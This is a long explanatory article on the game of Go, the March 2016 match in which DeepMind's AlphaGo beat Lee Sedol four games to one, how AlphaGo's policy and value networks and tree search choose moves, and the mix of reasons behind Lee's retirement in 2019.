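# Lee Sedol's reaction to AlphaGo, and how professional Go changed afterwards

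## What does a newcomer need to know about Go, its professionals and AlphaGo?

Go is a board game for two players that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. Koreans call it baduk and the Chinese call it weiqi. More than 40 million people know how to play, most of them in East Asia, where the best players are professionals with sponsors, leagues and a public following. In March 2016, in Seoul, a program called AlphaGo, made by the London-based artificial intelligence company Google DeepMind, beat one of the most successful of these professionals, Lee Sedol of South Korea, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019 and said one reason was that such programs could not be beaten. In the years after the match, other professionals changed how they open a game and how they train.

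### The rules and some vocabulary

The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines with 361 intersections, called points. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point, and Black goes first. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture a chain of connected enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it (along the lines, not diagonally). The whole chain then comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it.

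The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese rules, which governed the 2016 match, each side then counts its stones on the board plus its territory, the empty points it has surrounded. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation points called komi. Komi was 7.5 in the match, and the half point rules out a tie. Black needed at least 185 of the board's 361 points to win. If Black had 184, White would have 177 plus komi, or 184.5, and would win by half a point.

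When players differ in strength, the weaker one places handicap stones, usually two to nine, before the stronger player's first move. Among amateurs, a difference of one grade is worth roughly one stone. The number of handicap stones also measures how far computer programs lagged behind people.

In the opening, both sides stake out a nearly empty board. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a statistical study of professional games, concentrates on the first 30 moves because professionals have accumulated most of their shared knowledge about this stage. It cites Lee Chang-ho, the dominant Korean champion before Lee Sedol, who compared the opening to an architect's blueprint.

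Play usually starts in the corners, where territory takes fewer stones to enclose because two edges of the board already serve as boundaries. Over generations, players have worked out corner sequences, called joseki, that they regard as fair to both sides. Typically one player takes territory and the other gets influence, a wall of stones facing the open board that is worth few points for now but useful in any later fight nearby. How much influence makes up for a given amount of territory is a matter of judgement, and much of opening theory is debate over that question.

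The 3-3 invasion shows the problem. Suppose Black holds a corner with one stone on the fourth line from both edges. White plays underneath it, on the third line from both edges, and takes the corner, while Black gets a wall on the outside. Whether White has done well depends on how useful the wall is a hundred moves later, which nobody can calculate at the board.

The initiative (*sente* in Japanese) is the freedom to choose where to play next. A player who threatens to kill a group usually keeps the initiative, because the opponent has to respond. After a solid move that threatens nothing, the opponent has the initiative. Players will often accept a slightly worse result in one corner so they can play first in the next. Judging by komi, having the initiative on the empty board is worth about 7 points.

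### The professional world before 2016

A Go professional is a player certified by a recognised association. The important associations are the Korea Baduk Association (founded in 1945), Japan's Nihon Ki-in and the smaller Kansai Ki-in, and their counterparts in China and Taiwan. The American and European systems began only in 2012 and 2014 and remain small. Choi and colleagues found 1,242 professionals in the records of major games from 2015 to 2019.

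Professionals hold a grade from 1 dan to 9 dan. They earn promotion through results and are never demoted, so a 9 dan may be a reigning champion or someone who last won a title decades ago. The gap in strength between 1 dan and 9 dan is small, at most two or three handicap stones, and a newly qualified 1 dan will sometimes beat a 9 dan.

Becoming a Go professional is hard. *Dreams of fame at the School of Go* (The Jordan Times, 2016), an AFP report from Seoul published in the month of Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo, describes how players do it in Korea. Coaches picked out talented children at five or six. At the school named after Lee, many pupils practised for 12 hours a day, and some had left ordinary schooling and lived in a dormitory. The best entered an elite league of 132 trainees who played every week. Every two months, Korea's Go association replaced the lowest-ranked trainees and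 anyone who had turned 19. About 1,000 children were studying at specialist schools, and the association admitted 15 new professionals a year, in a profession of around 300. One trainee, Jo Min-soo, told AFP that "this is the only thing I can do". He had left school in 2013 to concentrate on Go and, at 18, was close to the age limit.

The Asia Business Daily's *A New Chapter for Korea Baduk Association* reports that Yoo Hajun has become the youngest Korean professional at age nine, breaking a record that had stood for 63 years.

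Professionals trained by solving reading problems (working out sequences in their heads), memorising joseki, replaying the games of past masters and playing a great deal. They also studied together. After a tournament game, the two opponents would normally replay it and discuss its turning points, often with colleagues watching. Professionals also met in study groups to test new opening ideas, and a sequence that held up there and then won games might become a joseki.

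This arrangement had no independent check. A move was considered good if the strongest players thought so and if people won with it, but winning was weak evidence because some two hundred other moves could also explain the result. Programs could not settle disputes because, as Choi and colleagues note, they played only at amateur level before AlphaGo. So judgements passed from strong players to weaker ones, and from teachers to children. While commenting on AlphaGo's first game against the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, the professional Xu Ying recalled that when her generation learned Go, "the teacher would never allow you to play a '3-3 point' so early" (*The Alpha and Omega of Go*, The World of Chinese, 2017). This is one player's memory, but one would expect such prohibitions where nobody could look up the answer.

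Many players also thought of Go as more than a contest, so they had more at stake than their ranking when they faced a computer. Confucius wrote about the game, and Chinese tradition counted it among the four arts of a scholar. Seo Kon-woo, a Korean professional, told AFP in March 2016 that it was "an art form and a natural philosophy as much as a sport".

### Lee Sedol in 2016

Lee was born on 2 March 1983 and grew up on Bigeumdo, an island off the south-west coast of Korea. He began to play at five and turned professional in 1995, at 12. According to AFP, the pressure of those years caused him to lose his speech temporarily when he was 12, and left him with a high, thin voice that made him reluctant to speak in public for years.

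In March 2003 Lee Sedol was still a 3 dan. He then beat Lee Chang-ho to win the LG Cup, an international title, and the association promoted him straight to 6 dan. By July, after another international title, he was 9 dan. By early 2016 he had won 18 international titles, and only Lee Chang-ho, with 21, had won more.

Fans knew Lee for inventive, combative play. The usual example is his April 2003 game against Hong Chang-sik, which featured a ladder, one of the first patterns a beginner learns. In a ladder, one player chases a chain of stones diagonally across the board, leaving it a single way out at each step, until it reaches the edge and is captured. If another stone of the same colour as the chain is in the path, the chain escapes and the pursuer is left with weak stones, which between professionals should be enough to lose the game. Lee started a ladder he could see would fail, continued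 it across the board, and used the stones it left behind to capture a large group of Hong's in the far corner, after which Hong resigned.

The opening was another matter. In an interview that was online by 2010, Lee called his own opening play very weak.

Lee was probably a little past his best when he met AlphaGo. He won 74 games and lost 14 in 2010, but won 53 and lost 27 in 2015. By then most observers considered Ke Jie, who was 18, the strongest player in the world. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) describes Lee as the top player "over the last decade", which doesn't claim that he was still the best.

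### Why Go had seemed out of reach

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the same approach failed in Go.

Go has far more possible sequences of moves than chess. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives the usual estimates. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn in a game of about 80 turns, and a Go player has about 250 in a game of about 150. Raising the number of moves per turn to the power of the number of turns gives roughly 10<sup>124</sup> possible sequences for chess and 10<sup>360</sup> for Go.

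Go was hard for computers because its positions are difficult to evaluate, as well as because of the game's size. Chess programs don't search to the end of the game either. They look some moves ahead, stop, and evaluate the position they have reached. Even a crude evaluation works fairly well in chess, since a side that has lost its queen for nothing is losing. Go has no similarly simple measure, because all stones are alike and the worth of each depends on whether its group will live and on what happens elsewhere on the board. Players said they judged this by intuition, which gave programmers little to work with.

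Go programs improved slowly. In 1998 strong players could still beat them after giving them a handicap of 25 stones or more. The main advance came in 2006, when the French researcher Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method judges a position by playing the game out from there many times, quickly and largely at random, and counting how often each side wins, rather than by applying rules. Such programs reached the level of good amateurs. In 2013 one of them, Crazy Stone, beat a Japanese 9 dan, Yoshio Ishida, with four handicap stones. Four stones is more than the gap between the weakest and the strongest professional. Silver and Hassabis report that experts thought a program that could beat an elite professional was at least another ten years away. According to Choi and colleagues, many professionals did not believe it would ever happen.

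In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2 dan, in private in London, and won all five games without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. Lee was much stronger than Fan, and the result changed few minds about his chances. Choi and colleagues write that Lee and other experts expected him to win every game. They had little evidence of AlphaGo's strength except the October games. By DeepMind's later measurement, the version that played Lee in March could have given the October version a three-stone handicap.

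### How AlphaGo chooses a move

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. It relied mainly on two of these networks. Silver and colleagues describe the October 2015 version, and the version that played Lee had a similar design.

The policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it on 28.4 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. After this training, it correctly predicted the human player's move in 57 percent of positions kept out of the training data, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. A copy of the network then played against older versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. This copy beat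 the original in more than 80 percent of their games.

The value network takes a position and returns a number between −1, a certain loss, and +1, a certain win. The number converts to a win rate, or estimated chance of winning, with 0 meaning 50 percent and +0.8 meaning 90 percent. When the team trained the network on complete human games, the network memorised them, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its error on unfamiliar positions was about twice its error on those it had trained on. The team then had the program play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each, which made the two errors almost equal.

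During a game the search combines the two networks. It runs a large number of simulations, and each goes through the same steps:

1. From the current position, the program follows a line of moves through the continuations it has explored so far. At each turn it takes the move with the highest total of two numbers: the average evaluation of that move up to now, and a bonus proportional to P/(1+N). P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it.
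2. When the line reaches a position outside the explored part, the program adds that position, and the policy network assigns probabilities to the moves available there.
3. The program evaluates the new position twice. The value network gives its estimate, and a much faster and cruder policy plays the game out to the end, which yields +1 or −1. AlphaGo takes the average of the two.
4. It passes the result back along the line and updates the average and the count of every move on it.

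When the time for the move runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often.

Because of the bonus, the program can arrive at a move that a human would dismiss. Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 40 percent and another 4 percent. The first move's bonus starts ten times as large, but after nine visits to that move it has shrunk to a tenth of its starting value and the two bonuses are equal. Which move the search examines next then depends on the evaluations. If the unlikely move keeps leading to good positions, the search keeps returning to it, and the program may end up playing it.

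The team also found that the original policy network, which imitated human players, worked better inside the search than the stronger copy, presumably because people choose from a wider range of promising moves. So this version of AlphaGo took its candidate moves largely from human practice, while its value network had learned to evaluate them from the program's games against itself. With this combination, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

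None of these steps rewards a larger margin. In training, a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, whether the margin was half a point or fifty. This has an odd effect when the program is ahead. For example, Black may lead late in the game but have one group that is not quite safe. Black can reinforce the group, or leave it and take more territory. The figures below are invented.

| | Reinforce the group | Take more territory |
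|---|---|---|
| If all goes well | Wins by 4 points, 99 times in 100 | Wins by 12 points, 90 times in 100 |
| If it goes wrong | Loses by 2 points, once in 100 | Loses by 20 points, 10 times in 100 |
| Average margin | +3.9 points | +8.8 points |
| Win rate | 99% | 90% |
| Average reward | +0.98 | +0.80 |

A player trying to win by as much as possible would take the territory. AlphaGo reinforces the group, giving up about five points on average to raise its win rate by nine percentage points. A series of such choices can shrink a comfortable lead to half a point while making the win more certain. For the same reason, when the program is behind, a reckless move that succeeds one time in ten is better than a sound one that leads to a narrow but certain defeat.

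Human professionals also play safe when they are ahead, but they judge their lead by counting points, and they like to keep some spare points in case they make mistakes. A program's move that gives points away therefore seems like a blunder to a commentator who counts the same way, even when the program's estimated chance of winning has gone up.

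## What happened in the five games of March 2016?

### Why the win over Fan Hui reassured people

The main evidence professionals had of AlphaGo's strength was its five formal games against Fan Hui, played from 5 to 9 October 2015. Fan lost the first by 2.5 points and resigned the other four. He also played five informal games against the program at 30 seconds a move and won two.

The 5–0 score worried professionals less than one might expect, because they could study the games and find mistakes in them. *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo*, an article from the Go teaching site Go Magic, describes a program that used familiar joseki, preferred cautious defensive moves and overlooked urgent points. Some players also doubted Fan's strength, since he had spent years in Europe, away from the strongest competition. The leading Chinese players Ke Jie and Mi Yuting put the program at the level of someone about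 to qualify as a professional. Lee placed it lower, at the top of the amateur ranks, and said in February that he could give it a handicap of one or two stones. He said he was unsure only whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

Lee may have been roughly right about the October version. But the program gained about three stones by March, so even if he could have given the old version two stones, the new one would have been about a stone stronger than he was. DeepMind based its three-stone figure on games between versions of the program, which can exaggerate progress.

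Computer scientists Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland, who had written game-playing programs, also expected Lee to win when Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported the Fan Hui result in January 2016. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, was unusual in giving the two sides an equal chance.

Lee Sedol was more careful by the press conference on 8 March, the day before the first game. *Go master* (Youkyung Lee, 2016), an Associated Press report, records his prediction that computers would one day defeat human players and that the beauty of the game would remain. He also told the BBC that he would miss sensing an opponent's breathing and energy, which often helped him decide on a move. *Korea* (2016), the American Go E-Journal's collection of its reports on the match, quotes his closing remark that a defeat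 might be bad for Go but "won't destroy the value of go itself".

### The terms

The match took place at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, and each game started at one in the afternoon. Each player had two hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. A player used up a period only by taking longer than 60 seconds over a move. The winner of the match would receive $1 million, which DeepMind promised to charities and Go organisations if AlphaGo won. Lee received $150,000 for playing and another $20,000 for the game he won. The two sides had agreed to play all five games whatever the score.

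Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player, sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. The program ran on Google's servers in the United States. DeepMind set it to resign if its estimated chance of winning fell below 20 percent.

| Game | Date | Lee's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Black | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | White | AlphaGo | 211 |
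| 3 | 12 March | Black | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | White | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Black | AlphaGo | 280 |

All five games ended in resignation, so the players never counted a final score.

### Game 1: the program starts a fight

Lee tried to take AlphaGo out of familiar positions with an odd seventh move on the right side. David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the website Go Game Guru, thought the move was a test of the program's opening and a mistake. AlphaGo answered it well and then started a fight, which surprised people who had studied its calm games against Fan. Michael Redmond, an American 9 dan who was commentating in English, couldn't tell whether the program had improved or adapted its style to a stronger opponent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues*. AlphaGo had no way to adapt to Lee in particular, so it had more likely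 improved.

Lee fought back from about move 81. At move 102 AlphaGo played deep inside his area on the right, and he thought for more than ten minutes before answering. Ormerod judged that Lee's move 129 lost the game. Lee resigned with almost half an hour still on his clock.

Commentators had considered the game close. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, his running record of the match, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis (2016) calls the players "neck-and-neck" throughout. But according to Go Magic, stronger programs from later years put AlphaGo comfortably ahead from an early stage. Andy Jackson of the American Go Association thought AlphaGo's habit of giving up points for safety might have led Lee to underrate it.

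"Actually, I never imagined that I would lose," Lee said at the press conference. He blamed an early error, praised the program's opening strategy and mentioned one move he thought no human would have played.

### Game 2: move 37

Lee played more safely the next day. After 36 quiet moves, AlphaGo placed a black stone in a fairly open area on the right side of the board, and many professionals watching thought it was a mistake.

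The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally from an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line. The defender then crawls along the third line, gaining two points of territory under each stone, while the attacker builds a wall on the fourth line facing the centre. Most players consider this a good trade for the attacker.

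Lee had a stone on the fourth line, and AlphaGo played diagonally above it, on the fifth. Beginners learned not to push an opponent along the fourth line, because the opponent gains three points of territory under each stone, and the rule of thumb was that no wall on the fifth line could make up for that.

After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. That figure was a prediction by AlphaGo's policy network, not a count from professional games, but Redmond and other professionals agreed that hardly anyone would have considered the move. AlphaGo played it because its search rated it highly despite the policy network's low estimate.

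Lee took unusually long to reply. He pushed upwards, AlphaGo extended towards the centre, and Lee made one more move there before AlphaGo played in the lower left. AlphaGo had given Lee some territory on the right in exchange for two stones facing the centre and the initiative.

The two stones became useful much later, when a fight that began in the lower left spread into the middle of the board. Lee extended a string of stones towards the right, and at move 119 AlphaGo blocked it with a stone directly beside the two. Lee would have had much more room there without those two stones.

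It is less certain that move 37 won the game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, a tenth-anniversary article, calls it decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. An Younggil, a Korean 8 dan who analysed the game at the time, admired the move but called Lee's reply "exquisite" and thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards. A later computer review supports the move itself. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a stronger and more recent program, would have played one exchange of moves elsewhere and then the same shoulder hit.

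During the game the commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead. A viewer in the Go forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* wrote that around move 150 the professional Kim Myungwan could find hardly any mistakes by Lee. Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo had been increasingly confident from the middle of the game. Late in the game, it played a move that seemed to give Lee a chance, and commentators called it a plain mistake. An suggested that such slack moves might be better read as "a declaration of victory", which fits a program that does not take the size of its lead into account.

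Lee resigned when he was more than ten points behind. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), he said he was "quite speechless", had never felt ahead and thought AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game. When asked about the program's weaknesses, he said he obviously hadn't found any. He now aimed to win at least one game.

### Game 3: the match is lost

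Lee spent that night going over the first two games with other Korean professionals. On 12 March he returned to the attacking style he was famous for. Playing Black, he built a large framework, a loose outline of future territory, and invited AlphaGo to enter so that he could attack it. AlphaGo entered at move 12. Its group looked weak, but Lee's attack gained him too little, and by move 48 he was defending.

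Jackson told Tanguy Chouard, who was reporting from Seoul for *Nature*, that Lee had lost the game by move 35. A passing DeepMind scientist said that this matched AlphaGo's own estimate. An thought that move 31 might have been the losing move.

Lee's last resort was a ko, a position in which the two sides could take turns capturing a single stone forever, so the rules forbid recapturing immediately. A player who wants the stone back must first play a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Whoever runs out of threats loses the ko, so the fight involves the whole board. Neither of the first two games had included a ko fight, and people online had started to speculate that AlphaGo avoided them because it handled them badly. Lee began a complicated one at move 131. AlphaGo was far enough ahead to play elsewhere during the fight and still came out ahead. Lee resigned at move 176.

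The third game convinced most of the remaining doubters. An and Ormerod concluded that AlphaGo was stronger than any known human player. Redmond had thought that Lee was looking for AlphaGo's weaknesses in the first two games instead of playing naturally. In the third game he saw Lee's true style, but Lee still lost.

At the press conference Lee apologised for failing to meet people's expectations. He spoke through an interpreter, so the English wording varies between reports. GBH's *Going, Going, Gone* (2016), a story from the American broadcaster NPR, quotes him as saying that he "kind of felt powerless". He explained each loss separately. He said that he had underestimated the program in game 1, and that after studying the game he believed he couldn't have won it even on a second attempt. In game 2 he said he had missed chances, although two days earlier he had said that he was never ahead.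 In game 3, he said, he had been unable to overcome the pressure, which was greater than any he had known in his career.

Lee then said that "today's defeat was Lee Sedol's defeat" and not a defeat of human beings. Newspapers quoted this remark the most.

This implies that a better player, or Lee on a better day, might have won, though it can also be heard as modesty or an attempt to console people. Chouard noticed that it came close to what Ke Jie had been saying less politely, that AlphaGo could beat Lee but not Ke. Most of the commentators Chouard spoke to disagreed. After analysing the first three games, Ke said he would very probably lose too, but he became confident again after the fourth.

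### Game 4: move 78

Lee had already lost the match when he played White on 13 March. The first eleven moves repeated those of game 2. He took territory along the edges and in the corners and let AlphaGo build a large area of influence across the top and the centre, which he planned to invade later. This approach, called *amashi* in Japanese, is very risky because a failed invasion leaves the opponent with an enormous territory. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports Redmond's view that Lee had been trying it without success since game 2.

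For most of the afternoon, Lee's approach seemed to be failing again. Several of his stones were isolated in the centre, AlphaGo was about ten points ahead, and commentators had begun to assume he would lose.

Move 78 was a wedge, a stone played between two enemy stones one empty point apart. It separated one of AlphaGo's black stones on the left from a chain of four on the right. Lee already had stones on the far side of that chain, and the wedge left it with only three empty points beside it. By filling those points, Lee could capture the chain and rescue his stranded stones. If AlphaGo used moves to save the chain, Lee might break out on the other side and ruin AlphaGo's territory in the centre. Neither threat was strong enough alone, but AlphaGo had to deal with both at once.

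AlphaGo's reply protected the stone on the left and let Lee take away another of the chain's empty points. This was a mistake, but AlphaGo still put its chance of winning at about 70 percent. Hassabis wrote during the game that the mistake came on move 79 and that AlphaGo's estimate did not reflect it until around move 87. Martin Müller, who studies computer Go, wrote in slides for a talk at the University of Alberta (2016) that AlphaGo needed to compromise by giving up part of the centre to keep the rest, but kept playing as if it could have all of it.

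The policy network contributed to this. According to Google, it gave move 78 a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37. The search had time to correct the low figure for move 37, which was AlphaGo's own move in game 2, but because move 78 was the opponent's, the search had probably spent almost no effort on it before Lee played it in game 4. AlphaGo then took its usual minute or so to reply. More time might not have helped, since AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high for several more moves, even with the consequences of the wedge on the board. David Silver, the lead researcher, said in a statement carried by the technology site beSUCCESS that a program which learns by playing itself has "holes in its knowledge" that are hard for it to find on its own, and that Lee had pushed AlphaGo into one.

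Once its estimated chance of winning fell, AlphaGo played a run of bad moves from 87 to 101. Some made threats that any professional would see and answer, and each of these lost points. AlphaGo was designed to maximize its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so when behind it played reckless moves that could work only if Lee blundered. Lee was in overtime but did not blunder, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

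Gu Li, a Chinese 9 dan and one of Lee's great rivals, called the wedge a "divine move" and said he had not seen it coming. Redmond called it brilliant on the day, but Garlock reports that by the following morning Redmond had gone through the variations and was convinced it didn't work.

Later analysis supports Redmond's second opinion. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion from the days after the game, a strong amateur who posts as Solomon argued that AlphaGo should have answered one point to the right of where it did, directly below the wedge. KataGo's review of the game in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) still gave Black a comfortable lead after move 78. So the wedge fails against correct play, but it was a reasonable choice. Lee was losing, every other move lost more simply, and Solomon also thought the wedge was the best move available. AlphaGo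 missed the better answer, and An admitted that he had not seen it either while he was watching.

The journalists applauded Lee as he entered the press conference. "I've never been congratulated so much just because I won one game," he said with a broad smile, according to the British Go Association, and he added that he would not exchange the win for anything in the world. AlphaGo seemed to him stronger with White. The rules called for a random choice of colours in the last game, but Lee asked for Black and Hassabis agreed. Lee wanted Black because he had already won with White and a win with Black would be worth more.

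### Game 5: a close finish, or not

If Lee won again, people might reasonably conclude that he had learned how to beat AlphaGo. He opened on 15 March as he had in game 1, taking territory in the corners, and played the first moves quickly. In *Challenge Match*, a commentary that uses AlphaGo's records of the game, Fan Hui remembers that Lee took off his watch after move 29 and that his hands were shaking.

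Between moves 48 and 58, AlphaGo tried to cut up Lee's position in the lower right and lost the stones it used. Redmond wondered whether it had missed a squeeze that human players learn as a standard pattern but a program would have to work out over a long sequence. He estimated the loss at about five points. Commentators thought Lee was now slightly ahead.

AlphaGo's records, however, show that its win rate hardly moved when it lost the stones. It stood at 56 percent after move 26 and above 70 percent by move 68, because the program had gained a solid wall and a large profit along the bottom. Fan places Lee's decisive error at move 79. Lee had gone into AlphaGo's framework to reduce it, and he made his group safe at once instead of running out into the centre. Fan believes that Lee would have run nine times out of ten, and that he played safe here because he thought he was winning. AlphaGo's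 win rate was 76 percent after its next move and 92 percent by move 144.

AlphaGo's estimates of its chances had been badly wrong two days earlier, so they can't be used to establish who was ahead in the middle of this game. Redmond said afterwards that it was hard to tell when AlphaGo had been ahead or behind. But the program's estimates for this game agree with the result, and Lee never caught up. Both players went into overtime, and AlphaGo played the endgame accurately. Lee resigned when he was about 2.5 points behind and only moves worth half a point were left.

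At the final press conference, Lee said he was sorry that the match was over and that he had lost. "I don't feel that AlphaGo is necessarily better than me," he said, in the British Go Association's version. *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (2016), a report by the German broadcaster DW, quotes him as saying that humans "still have a good chance". As he had after game 3, he said the defeat showed his own weaknesses and not those of humanity. He added that he had enjoyed all five games and had much studying to do.

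This confidence was easier to defend in March 2016 than it is now. Lee had won one of the last two games and narrowly lost the other. He supposed that a person could learn from such games faster than later evidence suggested, and he did not know how quickly DeepMind could make the program stronger.

### The response in Korea

Lee was already famous in South Korea, even among people who didn't play Go. Most of the major television networks carried the first game, according to RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo Beat a Go World Champion*, and on 13 March people in Seoul stopped in the street to follow game 4 on an outdoor screen. After Lee won that game, Fan writes, the top three items on every news station related to the match, and Lee had become a national hero. By the morning of the final game the press room was overcrowded, and the public broadcaster KBS suspended its normal schedule to show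 the game.

The attention helped Go, at least for a while. Google reported a surge in sales of Go boards in Korea, and Kim Seong-ryong, a Korean 9 dan who commentated on the match, saw more people take an interest in playing. Neither gave figures, and both had reason to welcome the growth. The Korea Baduk Association awarded AlphaGo an honorary 9 dan, the rank Lee held.

On 17 March, two days after the last game, the South Korean government responded by announcing that it would invest 1 trillion won (about $863 million) in artificial intelligence research over the next five years.

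## Why did Lee Sedol retire, and how much did AI have to do with it?

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, at 36, three years and eight months after the AlphaGo match, and gave AI as a reason. AI did matter to his decision, but he had other reasons too, including a long quarrel over money with the people who ran Korean Go. He had also walked away from competition once before, in 2009. Newspapers around the world left out this history and reported simply that he quit because a machine had beaten him.

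### The months after the match

Lee did not sound close to retiring when the match ended on 15 March 2016. According to DW, he said after the last game that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans". Gizmodo quotes him as saying that he had "come to question the classical beliefs a little bit" and so had more studying to do. He presumably meant accepted ideas about good and bad moves, such as the one AlphaGo had contradicted with move 37. He also said that he never wanted to play a match of that kind again.

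Lee continued to do well after the AlphaGo match. The Korea Times (2016) reported in June that he had earned about 400 million won more than Park Jung-hwan, who led the Korean rankings. Lee would have earned more than Park even without his fee from the DeepMind match.

Lee won 67 percent of his games from 2011 to 2015 and 63 percent from 2016 to 2018. The drop is small, and he had won only 58 percent in 2013, less than in any year from 2016 to 2018. These percentages are not adjusted for the strength of his opponents, and he won none of his 18 international titles after the AlphaGo match. But his results had been slipping since 2010, and nothing in them suggests that the defeat ruined his play.

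### He had tried to leave before

In June 2009, at a party on the eve of the Fujitsu Cup quarter-finals, Lee said that the next day's game might be his last, and he lost it. Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2009* (2009) explains that he had announced a temporary retirement from 1 July 2009 to the end of 2010. He had been quarrelling with the Korean association over its share of international prize money. He had skipped opening and awards ceremonies and refused to play in the Korean League, and the players' own association was under pressure to punish him. But he was playing again by February 2010, and that year was the best of his career.

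In February 2013, when he was 29, he again talked of leaving. He told an interviewer that he would "definitely retire and move overseas within three years", according to American Go E-Journal's *In Shocker, Lee Sedol Announces Retirement; May Move to U.S* (2013). He wanted to teach Go abroad and make it as popular as chess, and his wife and daughter had just moved to Canada. He also wanted to stop before he declined. "Competing and being at the top is an important part of who I am," he said. The E-Journal guessed that he could stay at the top for another four or five years, until 2017 or 2018.

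By May 2014 he had dropped the idea. According to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Retirement Plans Apparently On Hold* (2014), Go9Dan, a Go website he was involved in, had not worked out. Meanwhile, he had begun a ten-game match against his old rival Gu Li, and a source close to the matter believed this had revived his passion for the game. Lee won the match 6–2.

If Lee had kept to his February 2013 plan to retire in three years, he would have retired in February 2016, a month before he played AlphaGo.

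### The quarrel over money

On 17 May 2016, two months after the match, Lee sent a letter of resignation to the Korean players' association, which is separate from the Korea Baduk Association. According to an AFP report in The Sun (Malaysia), *S. Korean Go grandmaster seeks split with pro body*, members paid between 3 and 15 percent of their earnings into a reserve, which paid each retiring player up to 40 million won. Top earners complained that they put in far more than they could get back. At the 15 percent rate, Lee would have paid about 16 million of the 108 million won he received for second place in the MLily Cup, or two fifths of the largest possible payout.

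Lee also objected to mandatory membership in the players' association. Korean professionals had to belong to it to compete, although the forum user trout wrote in *Lee Sedol's resignation* that it was supposedly a fraternity with no written power to enforce rules. Lee's older brother, Lee Sang-hoon, also a 9 dan, resigned with him. A spokesman for the Korea Baduk Association told AFP that no professional had quit the players' group in its 50-year history.

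Lee kept playing in Korean tournaments after sending his resignation letter. The dispute continued too, and was in court by the time he retired.

This quarrel has nothing to do with AI. It began over the same issue at least seven years before AlphaGo and had already led Lee to stop competing once.

### March 2019: age and Ke Jie

In March 2019, after losing a special match to Ke Jie in Seoul, Lee said publicly for the first time that the year might be his last as a professional. He had just turned 36 and Ke was 21. According to China Daily's *Go master Lee Sedol retires, says AI 'cannot be defeated'* (2019), Lee mentioned how long he had been a professional and said he expected to find it difficult to beat young players.

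The forum thread *Lee Sedol 9p retires* contains English translations of Lee's remarks by a user called Kirby. In one remark, Lee has not quite decided between a leave of absence and retirement. A leave seemed half-hearted to him, but he worried that if he retired completely he would find it hard to come back. In another remark, he says his games with Ke seem more and more meaningless.

It isn't clear what he meant by that. Another user in the thread, John Fairbairn, pointed out that Lee had won 5 games against Ke and lost 13, and that for a couple of years the two had met mostly in exhibition games. Fairbairn suspected that Lee was simply feeling his age. Lee didn't mention AI in any of the remarks translated in the thread, which counts somewhat against the common story, since he was already talking about retirement and could easily have brought it up. Still, these are rough translations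 of a few sentences he spoke just after a defeat.

### The Yonhap interview

Lee submitted his retirement letter to the Korea Baduk Association on 19 November 2019. Sophos' *Master Go player retires citing AI supremacy* (2019) dates his interview with the South Korean news agency Yonhap to 25 November. Most of what people outside Korea know about his reasons for retiring comes from that interview.

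CNN quoted Lee as saying that, since AI arrived in Go, he had realised that "I'm not at the top even if I become the number one", however frantic his efforts, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

Lee was talking about what he would gain by fighting his way back to the top, though people usually take this to mean that AI had pushed him off it. He had not been number one for some time, and most observers already ranked Ke above him before the AlphaGo match. At 36, getting back would take an enormous effort, and if he succeeded he would be the best human player but still weaker than a program. For somebody who had said in 2013 that being at the top was part of who he was, this was a strong reason not to try. Age and AI are therefore hard to separate as reasons for his retirement.

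By 2019 he was also right about the programs. Since the match in Seoul, AlphaGo had beaten Ke, and DeepMind had trained a version that learned entirely by playing itself and beat an earlier version 100 games to none.

Lee had also come to attribute his own victory, in game 4, to a "bug" in AlphaGo's response. "My white 78 was not a move that should be countered straightforwardly," he said in an AFP story carried by Inquirer, *Go grandmaster says computers 'cannot be defeated'* (2019). He was a little hard on himself, since AlphaGo's mistake came from a gap in what it had learned, not from an ordinary programming error.

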